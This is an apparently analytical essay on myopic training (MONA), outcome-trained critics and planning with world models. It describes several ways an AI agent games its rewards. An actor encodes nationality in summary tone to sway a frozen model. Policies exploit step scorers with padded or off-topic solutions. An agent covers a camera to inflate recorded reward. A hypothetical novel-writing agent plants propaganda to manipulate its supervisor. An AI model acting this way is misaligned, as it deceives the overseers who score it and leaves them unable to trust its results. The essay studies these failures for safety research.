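The hacking still came back, because the actor learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the sentiment of the summary without mentioning it explicitly. The frozen model reacted to the sentiment, so changing the nationality in the applications again changed the decisions. The same myopic training had not produced this effect when approval came from the language-model rater.

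An example with invented numbers shows how one-step training can make a summary's tone depend on nationality. An English applicant earns a little more than he spends, so his label is "reject" although his cash flow is positive. Suppose the frozen model accepts him 80% of the time after a neutral summary and 40% of the time after a gloomy one. The neutral summary gets an average approval of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the gloomy one gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training makes gloomy summaries more likely for this applicant. For a Welsh applicant whose label is "accept" although his cash flow is negative, the same arithmetic favours a cheerful summary. Nationality is the only feature that reliably separates the two cases, so the tone comes to follow it. The actor needs no plan for this and never receives a reward from a later step.

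In the causal diagram, grounded approval adds the arrow that MONA forbids, because the summary affects the frozen model's decision, which in turn affects the approval. The actor no longer has an incentive to cooperate with its later self, but it now has an incentive to influence the frozen model.

Freezing the later policy therefore protects less than the earlier calculation in the camera example suggested. There, the frozen copy delivered two boxes one time in ten, so covering the camera scored 4.4 and the actor prepared instead. But that rate depends on the state in which the actor leaves the copy. Suppose the actor can cover the camera and also leave the second box on the edge of the hole, where the copy knocks it in half the time. Covering then scores 6, and the actor does it, even though the copy's policy has not changed.

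This can happen only if the frozen model reacts to something the actor controls and the score for its decision contains the flaw. If the experimenters had scored the frozen model only on whether its decision matched the applicant's cash flow, a summary that conveyed nationality would not have raised the score. But designers who can write such a score can also use it as the reward, so they would not need grounded approval to avoid this hack. When they can't write one, the rollout carries the flaw in the final reward back to the earlier step, which myopic training was meant to prevent.

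Farquhar and colleagues also used a frozen model to measure how much an agent's success depends on reading its own summaries. They gave the agent's summaries to the frozen model, subtracted the frozen model's reward from the agent's, and divided the difference by the agent's reward. A result of 50% means the frozen model earned half as much reward as the agent from the same summaries.

The figure was low early in ordinary training, when the frozen model did almost as well as the agent, so the agent's first hack worked even on a reader that had learned nothing during training. The figure rose later, as the agent learned signals that it could decode better than the frozen model could. A high figure doesn't show hacking by itself, since it was also about 50% for MONA agents, which did not hack but wrote neutral summaries and learned to decide well from them. The change during ordinary training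 is still relevant to grounded approval, because a frozen reader rules out the later hack, which needs two cooperating steps, but not the earlier one, which needs only a reader with ordinary reactions to tone.

This is one experiment on a two-step task, using a language model from 2024. A feature the agent was not supposed to use also predicted the label perfectly, which gave the agent a strong incentive to use it. A less suggestible decision maker might have taken longer to sway. I still give the result a lot of weight, because slightly wrong outcome measures and readers whose decisions depend on wording are both common.

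Some comments on the blog post propose similar designs. Someone who later joined the MONA project described an idea they had had earlier, in which a weaker model finishes the task after each step a stronger model takes, and the weaker model's result is the stronger model's reward. They noted that the weaker model might be manipulated into a multi-step hack. Another commenter suggested a trusted weaker model that judges the stronger model's advice and gradually learns which advice works. The reply was that a judge trained to solve the task will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests, and will then stop constraining it. Training a judge on task reward makes it an outcome-trained critic, even if it was independent at first.

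### Step scorers trained on final answers

Developers of language models have built critics in much the same way as grounded approval, in order to save human labour. A model that solves a mathematical problem in twenty lines gets a clear result only at the end, and paying people to check every line is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a scorer that rates each step of a solution and learns without any human labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the formula behind such labels. From a given step t, a model called the completer finishes the solution several times, and the label is the share of attempts that end in the known correct answer:

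$$c_t=\frac{\text{number of correct completions from step } t}{\text{number of all completions from step } t}$$

If six of eight completions are correct, the step gets 0.75. $c_t$ estimates the value of the position after step t under the completer's policy, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It is an outcome-trained critic that assumes later behaviour is fixed.

Completing the solution many times from every step is slow. The 2024 work speeds this up by looking only for the first mistake, on the grounds that a scorer needs labels only up to that point. It first completes the solution many times from the middle. If none of these completions is correct, the first mistake is probably in the first half. Otherwise, it is probably in the second. Repeating this on that half finds the mistake in a 16-step solution after about four rounds of completions instead of 16.

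The scores in *Math-Shepherd* correlated strongly with human annotations and were useful both for checking solutions and for reinforcement learning. Outcomes and judgement therefore mostly agree in mathematics, as expected, because nothing the model writes can change the correct answer. The scores can still mislead in smaller ways, since a faulty step scores well if the completer usually recovers from it and a brilliant step scores poorly if the completer can't follow it up.

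The same method would go wrong in the test-writing task. Suppose an agent has written ten copies of a trivial test. Almost any program the completer writes will pass them, so their label is close to 1. If the agent instead writes ten varied tests, some programs will fail, and the label will be lower. A scorer fitted to these labels would give trivial tests higher scores, and a myopic actor trained on those scores would learn to write them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore list *Math-Shepherd*'s method among those their rule about approval excludes.

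People often call step scores "process supervision" whether they come from outcomes or from judgement. One commenter asked whether MONA is just process-based feedback without outcome-based feedback. The reply was that MONA also stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps, which is a largely separate choice. The ordinary agents in the main experiments got the same step scores as the MONA agents, but hacked because later rewards also counted. The actor with grounded approval hacked even though later rewards did not count, because its step scores came from outcomes. The main experiments avoided multi-step hacking only when step scores came from judgement and later rewards did not count towards earlier steps.

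### Judging after the fact

A human overseer, like a rollout, can take outcomes into account by waiting to see how things turn out. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" in his 2020 critique. The overseer watches the whole episode and then scores every action, and the algorithm credits each action only with its own score. Ngo found the idea interesting because it removes much of the handicap of myopic training, in which the overseer has to predict everything. Some evidence about an action also appears only later. For example, if an agent changes its plan as soon as the overseer starts paying attention, this suggests that the original plan was manipulative, and an overseer who has seen the change can give that plan a lower score.

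Shah had suggested the same procedure in their discussion, to answer the complaint that myopic training prevents overseers from seeing the medium-term consequences of an action. Ngo replied that the procedure gives up the safety benefit of myopic training. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking that the final state is excellent, the overseer will look back and approve of every action that led there, and training will reinforce them all. An ordinary agent would learn the same thing from a high reward at the end, except that the training algorithm would assign credit to the earlier actions instead of the overseer.

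Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over some number of steps should give the scores before that many steps have passed. But he thought many rewards fail without any manipulation. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring its individual actions would not have approved of the circling, whether they watched it live or afterwards. Ngo answered that the same person, watching an ordinary agent just as carefully, would have noticed the circling and changed the reward.

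They didn't resolve this, and both points seem right to me within their range. Judging after the fact works when the overseer can see what went wrong, which depends on whether the actor can tamper with the later evidence. In the camera example, an overseer who relies on the recorded reward will raise the score for covering the camera to 8, while an overseer with a second camera will lower it.

Liang and colleagues make the opposite case to MONA's in *RLHS* (2025). They study chatbots that advise customers, which developers often train on how satisfied the user is at the end of the conversation. Suppose a customer wants a television with a particular feature, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that a cheap one has it. She gives a good rating and discovers the mistake a week later. Her rating depended on a forecast of how happy she would be with the purchase, and the chatbot earned its reward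 by making that forecast wrong. To separate the feedback from the forecast, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, in which a person or a second language model sees a simulated outcome of the conversation, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs, before giving the rating.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that this solves a different problem. Misleading a customer in one answer is a single-step hack, which they do not claim MONA prevents. They argue that feedback given after the outcome encourages multi-step hacks, and they cite the loan experiment as an example. For future systems that surpass people, they consider it safer to keep feedback based on foresight and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

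The reply is fair, but it leaves the customer with a misleading chatbot until those other means exist. Hindsight feedback looks like the better choice for a chatbot that only answers questions and has no later chance to interfere with the result. The loan experiment is a reason to be careful about who plays the customer in the simulation. If a language model does, the chatbot can learn which phrases lead the simulated customer to report a happy purchase, much as the actor in that experiment learned which tone led the frozen model to the right label. This risk is smaller when the outcome is a fact that the wording can't affect, such as whether the television has the feature.

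Shah has also suggested a limited form of hindsight for MONA itself. A commenter on the blog post worried that a MONA agent operating a computer would learn actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that a weak agent booking a restaurant table would probably be inefficient but not useless. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", they will see the menu in the agent's history and approve going back, and next time they are likely to approve "Book". He did not claim that such an agent would match one trained on outcomes.

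For this kind of agent, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action before scoring it, because this seems safe and avoids silly mistakes. The theorem about incentives allows this, since it only rules out letting the overseer see later states. But it makes the length of a step more important, because the agent can now influence its score through anything it can fake within one action and its immediate result. Shah suggested that for an agent that acts through single clicks, each step should contain perhaps a hundred of them. That gives the overseer something meaningful to judge, but it also gives the agent a hundred clicks in which to arrange what the overseer sees.

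## How an actor exploits its critic's mistakes

An actor that can use a hundred clicks in one step has many ways to get a high score from its critic, and training reinforces whichever one scores highest. A mistake by the critic probably accounts for part of that score. This can happen without the actor trying to deceive anyone. Even if the critic's errors are random, picking the highest estimate favours actions that the critic overrates.

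### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each is off by an independent random error, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the actor picks the action with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.54, and gets 0. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse with more options. The highest estimate averages about 2.5 among a hundred actions and 3.2 among a thousand.

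Exploiting the critic's mistakes does no harm if all the actions are equally good. It does harm when the critic is less accurate on bad actions than on good ones, which is likely because critics learn most about what actors usually do. Suppose one familiar action is worth 5 and the critic scores it exactly. The actor can also try unfamiliar actions that are worth 0, which the critic scores with errors that have a standard deviation of 2.

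| Number of unfamiliar actions | Chance that at least one scores above 5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

The critic is equally good in all three rows, which differ only in how thorough the search is. The most thorough search almost always ends with a worthless action.

In the camera example, the overseer scores preparing at 5 and covering at 4. Covering can score higher only if at least one of the scores is wrong by 0.5 or more. If both scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, covering scores higher about 8% of the time, and with a standard deviation of 1, about 24%. If the overseer makes fresh errors in every episode, they average out and the actor still learns to prepare. A fixed critic network makes the same error every time, so if that error makes covering score higher, the actor learns to cover the camera. The result is much worse than the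 mistake that caused it, because once the camera is covered, the actor delivers two boxes and collects the recorded 8 without a second mistake by the overseer.

### From Q-learning to reward models

Reinforcement learning researchers first saw this problem in Q-learning, which always uses the highest estimate among the next actions and so turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. Suppose every state offers ten actions whose true value is zero, the critic's errors are as above, and γ is 0.9. On average, the critic overestimates the highest-rated action in each state by 1.54 because of its errors there, plus 0.9 times the overestimate in the next state. The total overestimate settles at 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 15.4.

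In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates. One picks the action and the other supplies its value. If their errors are independent, the second set won't tend to overrate an action just because the first did. This doesn't help when both sets share a flaw. For example, two critics fitted to the recorded reward will both score covering the camera at 8.

Ordinary agents also correct some overestimates by acting on them. When the agent tries an overrated action and gets less reward than predicted, the critic lowers that action's score. MONA loses this correction, because the rule that keeps the 8 out of the score for covering the camera also keeps out the evidence that an honest-looking action doesn't work.

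Reward models have the same weakness. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a network called a reward model to their preferences, and train the chatbot to score well with it. If they leave the reward model unchanged while the chatbot improves, nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier research on this. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training against a learned reward eventually makes the true performance worse, and that a larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that the problem is associated with answers moving away from the reward model's training data.

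### Policies that exploit step scorers

Recent work shows that policies can also severely exploit step scorers. Tiwari and colleagues attacked three open scorers for mathematical reasoning. Two were versions of Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance of success after each step. The third, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step, so a solution gets the score of its worst step.

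The first test measured how changes to the solutions affected their scores. Rewording or padding a solution changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should with a good scorer. But when a solution was paired with an unrelated question, the Qwen scorer mostly kept the score high. The larger Skywork scorer typically lowered the score by about 0.8 for these mismatches, but was weaker at penalizing false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

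Tiwari and colleagues next used the scorers' gradients to search for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string also worked on a later year's problems, raising the score from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings consisted mostly of connecting words like "Therefore" and formatting marks. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose much less, and the Qwen scorer's average fell. They think the Qwen scorer was protected by using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, because raising one step's score lowered others.

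The last test most closely resembles an actor with a critic. They trained a small language model on competition problems, with the step scorer as its only feedback. The model's scores rose above 0.9 while it solved fewer than 4% of the problems, and they attribute 43% of the gain in score to style. Training against Skywork produced elaborate but faulty reasoning. Qwen had resisted the token search but was still easy to exploit, and training against it produced very short answers that avoided errors by containing almost nothing.

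The 4% is partly due to the task. These problems are very hard for a model of that size, so it could hardly have raised its score by solving them. Developers also usually check the final answer.

Mixing step scores with other rewards doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%, the model split its solutions into more and more steps. Under a different reward, which had no penalty on the number of steps, it collapsed to single-step solutions. In a third case, the model failed the problem, then added a different, already solved problem and got a full score of 1.0.

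All these exploits fit inside one answer. If developers treat an answer as one step, myopic training does nothing to prevent them.

Such hacking may also become more common as models improve. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies coding models whose work is graded by an imperfect automatic checker. It measures how well a model can predict what the checker will accept, separately from whether the model cheats. Visible hacking appeared only in models that showed this ability, and both appeared above a threshold in scale. The result held for more than one model family. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen the ability, while safety behaviour partly kept models from acting on it. These results come from one environment, but they suggest that a weak actor's failure to exploit its critic is weak evidence about whether a stronger one would.

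### Is this a smaller danger than multi-step hacking?

Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks the easier problem largely because an agent has fewer ways to trick its overseers in one step. Lindner told Filan that the agent has far more strategies for tricking people when they oversee ten steps than when they oversee one step of the same size. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten options for one step and ten billion for ten steps. If the errors in scoring whole plans were independent and normal, as in the first example, the best-looking plan would be overrated by a little over 6, compared with 1.54 for the best-looking action.

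Lindner also thinks that once an agent following a long plan has drifted into a situation nobody understands, people tend to trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement. He expects the steps that prepare a hack to look odd, so an overseer who scores each step can penalize the first of them.

Designers can often patch a single-step hack once they know about it. In MONA's coding task, for example, a small length penalty removed the incentive to hard-code the expected answers. The MONA paper adds that a single-step hack is more likely to be useless than dangerous, because one step has limited effects and gives the agent little reason to gather resources.

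But a far-sighted critic weakens this argument. Without a critic, the actor can gain only the reward from one step, whereas the critic's score for a step includes an estimate of everything that follows. An actor can therefore raise its score a great deal by misleading the critic about the distant future. A proposal for a twenty-year research programme is a single step, and under MONA's rules nobody may wait to see whether the benefits arrive before scoring it. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its proposed action makes single-step hacking more likely, although overseers will often need the explanation.

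Comparing one step with ten is fair when the steps are clicks, but much less fair when one step is a three-paragraph argument, because a step of text also offers far more than ten options.

### The propaganda novel

Ngo went further and argued that a myopic agent can learn to manipulate its supervisor over many steps. In his thought experiment, developers train an agent to write bestselling novels. They allow it only one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that it can't manipulate anyone in a single paragraph. The argument runs as follows:

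1. The agent plans a whole novel that is good but contains propaganda in favour of AI, and writes the first paragraph.
2. The supervisor has to judge how promising the paragraph is, so she predicts the rest of the book.
3. Her prediction is good enough to contain the propaganda. She reads it in her own forecast, and it influences her.
4. She gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score, which reinforces the planning that produced it.

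The supervisor might note that propaganda is coming without working out what it says. Ngo replies that the supervisor wouldn't know whether the propaganda helps the book sell, so she would have to analyse it closely enough to see its effects. By assumption, she can't tell in advance what will manipulate her, since otherwise she wouldn't need myopic training.

If the supervisor's forecast is too vague to reproduce the propaganda, Ngo argues, it is also too vague to reward any other plan that depends on such details. A supervisor who trains an agent to build a rocket must understand why particular nuts and bolts are needed months before anyone uses them. He thinks engineering depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so a supervisor who can foresee the rocket can also foresee the propaganda.

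The dilemma is serious, but its second half seems weaker than its first. An engineer can approve a bolt because it matches an agreed drawing, without imagining the whole launch. People supervise much skilled work this way, and when they do, propaganda in a later chapter can't influence them.

When Filan put the argument to him, Lindner agreed that the manipulative policy could be optimal under myopic training. He thought training was much less likely to find it, because that argument starts with an agent that already plans far ahead and is trying to fool its supervisor. The case for MONA is about which small changes to an ordinary agent the training reinforces.

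Filan answered with a story in which small changes are enough. An AI makes chemicals for him to evaluate and accidentally produces one that would make him slightly woozy and happy. He imagines taking it, foresees that he would then give a thumbs up, and decides that the AI must be on the right track. His approval reinforces the chemical, and training pushes the AI towards slightly stronger ones. Filan admitted that the story is unrealistic and requires him to reason badly. Lindner accepted the mechanism, which he described as the outcome reward leaking into the approval, but disagreed about how often it would occur. He also suggested that simulating the future offers some protection, because a person who watches himself take a drug and then praise it would be more wary of the drug than someone who has already taken it.

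Filan concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who only partly understands what the agent is doing. In the camera example, an overseer who doesn't foresee the second box gives covering the camera a score of 4, and one who foresees it and knows how it got there disapproves. The dangerous overseer correctly predicts a reward of 8 but doesn't see why it is so high. Lindner thought such an overseer would be rare, because he found it hard to imagine someone who predicts the future well but misses what is wrong with how the agent gets there.

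Filan then offered a more ordinary case, in which the AI sets up a company, hires a person or writes a program to pursue some goal. The overseer can predict that the goal will be reached but not how. She could refuse to approve such actions, but she would have to recognize them, and many normal actions delegate a goal to somebody. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid approving actions only because of their predicted result, and said he had no general answer. The case seems more likely than he allowed, because managers routinely approve plans for their expected results without asking about every method that others will use.

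### Small errors in approval and small errors in reward

Shah's main argument for myopic training is that a small error in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while a small error in approval probably won't. He thinks most simple rewards encourage an agent to seek power, but approval rarely does unless the overseer thinks seeking power is right.

Ngo answered that if an overseer approves of whatever she correctly expects to bring in more berries, a berry-collecting agent learns to seek power, just as it would if it were rewarded for each berry. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo said she could equally well change the reward, as with the boat race. Shah agreed in principle but thinks people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards.

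They also disagreed about what makes an error small. If a few paragraphs of propaganda sway an overseer, her scores may be wrong in very many situations because of a single fault in how she produces them. Another participant suggested that independent errors on separate questions do little damage, but one wrong conclusion can do a lot if it feeds into many later judgements.

The same distinction applies to an argument by Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, that approval would produce a dangerous policy only if many nearly independent judgements all favoured it. Suppose a plan needs ten steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that she approves all ten is one in ten billion. If they all come from one mistaken belief that she holds with a probability of 10%, the chance is one in ten. Ngo denied that the judgements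 are independent, since the overseer asks of every action whether it leads to the outcome she wants. Turner replied that even if an agent does learn to manipulate, it needn't seek power.

Turner's point is strongest when a plan has many odd steps and the overseer judges each one afresh. The camera example needs only one bad judgement, because the second step earns recorded reward. Shah's claim is also weaker for very capable agents. He expected overseers to remain more capable than the agents they train, for example by using AI assistants, and accepted that myopic training might be no better than ordinary training if an agent was more capable than its overseer.

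Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, pointed out an exception to Ngo's argument. Developers who train an agent to imitate its overseer score each output by how closely it matches what the overseer would have produced. The overseer never judges the output itself, so the agent gains nothing from a paragraph that would sway her unless she would have written it herself. Ngo thought this reasonable but doubted that imitation would be competitive with other methods. Imitation removes the critic that the actor could exploit, but the critic was also there to help the actor improve on the overseer.

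### Searching for high marks

In 2022 Turner argued more broadly against designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. In the second case, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Similarly, an AI that aims for a high score from a judge of diamond-making plans isn't trying to make diamonds, and it has a reason to exploit any mistake the judge makes. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

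The argument concerns what the finished agent wants, and it doesn't rule out grading an agent during training. It therefore applies most directly to a critic used at run time, where the system is built to search for the highest score. If developers use the critic only in training, the argument applies to the extent that the actor has learned to pursue high scores.

Turner also accepts that the number of options matters. An approval-directed agent searches over single actions, which are far fewer than whole plans. He expects the problem to be manageable if the list of actions is short, but if an action can be a few paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find actions that fool the grader.

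Shah replied that Turner's alternative has a similar weakness. The mother has to instil the value somehow, and may produce a child who loves difficult work, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse grades. A developer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for diamonds and rewards it may end up with an AI that makes pictures. The danger remains even if the agent considers only two or three plans, because something must have selected them. Shah added that a grader need not be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors, and that the grader could have access to all of the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

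Turner answered that the two failures differ, because an agent with imperfect values may stumble on a plan that fools it but doesn't want to be fooled, whereas an agent that wants high marks searches for such plans. The arithmetic in the table above supports him, since the damage came from the size of the search. It doesn't show that instilling values directly is easier, and Shah seems right that nobody has a reliable way to do it.

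In a comment on the post *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities*, someone else who disagreed with Turner argued that optimizing against a learned reward is sometimes unavoidable. If there is no good behaviour to copy and little chance to learn by trial and error, a system has to plan with a world model and score the results with a learned reward. The commenter wasn't convinced that such a system would be hard to align, and saw over-optimization as the main threat.

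Designers can also limit how hard the system searches. Farquhar and colleagues mention quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The agent picks at random from the best part of a range of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example with ten worthless actions, picking at random from the top five reduces the average overestimate from 1.54 to about 0.74. The agent is then less likely to choose a rare action with an extremely high score. But quantilization protects less against a hack that is among the ordinary options. With accurate scores of 1, 5 and 8, an agent that picks at random from the best two first moves still covers the camera half the time.

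## Short planning inside a learned world model

In the setups described so far, a critic scores each option directly, and the actor takes the highest-scoring one or picks at random from the best few. Many systems instead use a learned world model to predict the state an action leads to, and a critic to score that state. They can then simulate a few steps before acting and use the critic's score to account for everything after those steps.

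### Predicting, evaluating and selecting

In the camera example, an accurate world model predicts that idling ends the episode and that two boxes can go into the hole once the camera is covered, but it doesn't rank these outcomes. The table shows what happens as designers add other components to the model.

| Parts | What the system has to go on | First move |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Four possible futures, unranked | None |
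| World model and reward function | Returns of 1, 5, 4 and 8, but no rule for choosing | None |
| The same, with a search one step ahead | Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 | Idle |
| The same, with a search two steps ahead | Returns of 1, 5, 4 and 8 | Cover the camera |
| One-step search and an outcome-trained critic | Scores of 1, 5 and 8 | Cover the camera |
| One-step search and the overseer's values | Scores of 1, 5 and 4 | Prepare |

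Every row uses the same world model. To choose actions that lead to a distant payoff, an agent needs a rule for selecting actions and either a search long enough to reach the payoff or a critic that already accounts for it.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent with a world model of this kind. The model predicts the next video frames from past frames and actions, and it is designed so that the agent's current task cannot directly affect the predictions. In one test, a person played inside the model, supplying the goals and the mouse and keyboard actions while the model generated the resulting video. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat.

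A predictor without goals can still be biased towards success if it is trained mostly on successes. An actor practising inside it would then learn that careless plans work. For part of its training, Dreamer 4 uses extra recordings in which a player completes one of the agent's tasks. Hafner and colleagues don't train the predictions on these recordings, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations".

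### Systems that plan a few steps ahead

MuZero, which plays board games and Atari video games, keeps the three jobs less separate. It learns a world model without access to the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained the model to predict only the reward, the value and the moves that a search would prefer. Its internal states need not correspond to positions on a board. Before each move, MuZero searches through many imagined lines of play and uses the critic to score the positions they reach. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules. In Go, its learned model did as well as a perfect one even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds a move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training.

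MuZero also trains its actor to imitate the results of the search. In the Atari games, the trained actor played well with almost no search, which Schrittwieser and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had internalized the benefits of searching. The agent would therefore keep much of its foresight if developers switched off the search.

TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots and plans only three steps ahead. As Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe it, each decision takes four steps:

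1. The planner samples 512 sequences of three actions, some of them suggested by a learned policy.
2. The world model predicts the three rewards and the state that each sequence leads to, and the critic estimates the return from there.
3. The planner samples new sequences close to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot carries out only the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state.

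Hansen and colleagues note that without a critic, a plan of fixed length would be only locally optimal and unlikely to solve the full task. They use a discount factor of 0.99 for tasks of 500 decisions and 0.95 for tasks of 100. If every step earned the same reward, the three planned steps would make up about 3% (1 − 0.99³) of the discounted return in the longer tasks and 14% in the shorter ones, and the critic's estimate would make up the rest.

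This critic learns from recorded experience by a one-step rule like the one in actor-critic learning. Its estimates assume that the learned policy takes over after the plan ends, and the algorithm trains that policy to maximize those estimates. Training therefore pushes the critic toward the long-horizon optimum, although the planner plans at most three steps ahead. In the original version of the method, described in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the system starts as a one-step actor with a critic, and the planning horizon lengthens early in training, because an inaccurate model would otherwise dominate the plan.

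*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the critic at the end of the plan but lowers the critic's score when several critics disagree. This should discourage plans that lead to unfamiliar states, where a high score is more likely to be wrong. Like double Q-learning, this method doesn't help when the critics share a flaw.

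After learning from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, Dreamer 4 trains its actor on imagined sequences and doesn't search at run time. The critic learns from the rewards the system predicts in those sequences, and its estimates let the actor pursue rewards beyond the end of a sequence. The previous version, DreamerV3, also trains an actor in imagination but collects new experience from the game. It learned to find diamonds from about 1,400 hours of its own play, with some shortcuts for crafting.

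| System | How it uses the world model | What the critic learns from | Length of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, board games | 800 simulations per move, with a model trained on five-step predictions | The final result | A whole game |
| MuZero, Atari | 50 simulations per decision, with the same five-step training | Several recorded rewards, then the search's own estimate | A whole game |
| TD-MPC2 | Three-step plans | One recorded reward, then the critic's own estimate | 100 to 500 decisions |
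| Dreamer 4 | Practice for the actor | Predicted rewards in imagined play | Up to 72,000 actions |

The last figure is for one-hour episodes at 20 actions a second. People who know the game take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes and made an iron pickaxe, the step just before, in 29%, up from 17% before training in imagination.

Dreamer 4's critic could not have guided the search for diamonds from the start, because its discount factor of 0.997 per step gives a reward one minute away less than 3% of its full weight and a reward 20 minutes away almost none. The long-range plan came from a fixed list of 25 instructions, from collecting logs to mining diamonds, which the system followed one at a time. The critic only had to predict rewards up to the end of the current instruction. The long-range plan is easy to check because anyone can read the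 list.

### Two horizons

Designers don't always have such a list, and without one the critic has to span the whole task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard this is on four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as moving a set of cubes into place and walking a humanoid through a giant maze, with up to a billion recorded steps for each. None of the four standard methods solved all of the tasks, even with all the data, and none made any progress on the cubes. Larger networks helped a little on some tasks, but not enough.

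Park and colleagues blame two kinds of horizon. The value horizon is the number of successive updates it takes for information about a reward to reach the start of the task. The policy horizon is how far ahead the policy's goal lies. The right action for a distant goal depends on the situation in a complicated way, so a policy can have trouble with distant goals even if its critic is perfect.

One experiment demonstrated the value problem with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states, each with a correct action that moves the agent one state forward and a wrong action that sends it back to the start. The experiment compared Q-learning that updates from one reward plus an estimate of later rewards with a version that uses 64 rewards before the estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end passes through 4,096 updates to reach the start in the one-reward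 version and 64 in the 64-reward version.

As the locks got longer, the one-step version failed before the other. Both versions fitted their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Each of its targets contained the error of the next estimate, so the errors accumulated.

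On the robot tasks, using several rewards per update often helped a lot. On other tasks, it helped to shorten the policy horizon by having one policy choose a subgoal and another choose the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA, the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them all. SHARSA imitates the recorded behaviour to propose several subgoals, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. Its critic estimates value as if the recorded behaviour will continue, so this selection is close to the single round of improvement in earlier experiments, but applied to subgoals.

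A shorter value horizon in this sense doesn't make the critic short-sighted. Both versions of Q-learning in the lock experiment have the same correct values, and the 64-step version learns them better. In the camera example, training with one-step updates began to strengthen covering the camera only on the third visit. A two-step update would use both recorded rewards at once, so the first visit would already give 0 + 8 − 5 = +3. Accumulating errors currently limit the length of the hacks an outcome-trained critic can support, and methods that reduce these errors to improve performance will also weaken that limit.

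### Flaws that exist only in imagination

An actor that practises in a world model can only exploit what the model contains. Suppose nobody covered the camera in the recorded episodes. The model might then predict that the episode ends after the first box, whether or not there is a sheet over the lens. Covering the camera would never lead to an imagined reward of 8, so the actor would learn to prepare. Similarly, imagined practice can't reinforce tampering with the training program or misleading an overseer if the model doesn't include them.

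This protection depends on gaps in what the model has learned, and developers are trying to close them. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of their world model on videos from all parts of Minecraft, but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary game world. They then tested its predictions of the effects of actions in two other worlds, which have different blocks and landscapes. It scored 76% and 80% on two measures of image accuracy, relative to a model trained with actions from all parts of the game. They suggest pretraining future models on general internet videos. Such a model could well learn what happens when someone covers a camera, even if nobody does so in the task's own records.

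If the world model does contain the hack, training in imagination doesn't prevent it, because the learned reward function will predict the recorded 8. The actor can then practise covering the camera thousands of times before doing it in reality. Developers who watch the imagined episodes might notice this early, while it is still harmless. They can watch Dreamer 4's episodes because it generates video, but the internal states of MuZero and TD-MPC2 aren't designed to be decoded into images.

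World models also introduce their own flaws. In the large version of Oasis, another learned simulator of Minecraft, a player who places a few blocks soon sees large structures they never built. An agent rewarded for building walls in this simulator could learn to place a few blocks and wait. Hafner and colleagues describe their own model as "far from a full clone of the game", with a short memory and an inventory whose contents sometimes change. They start every imagined sequence from a real recording and penalize the actor for moving far from the behaviour it learned by imitation. Both measures probably keep the actor close to situations that the model predicts well.

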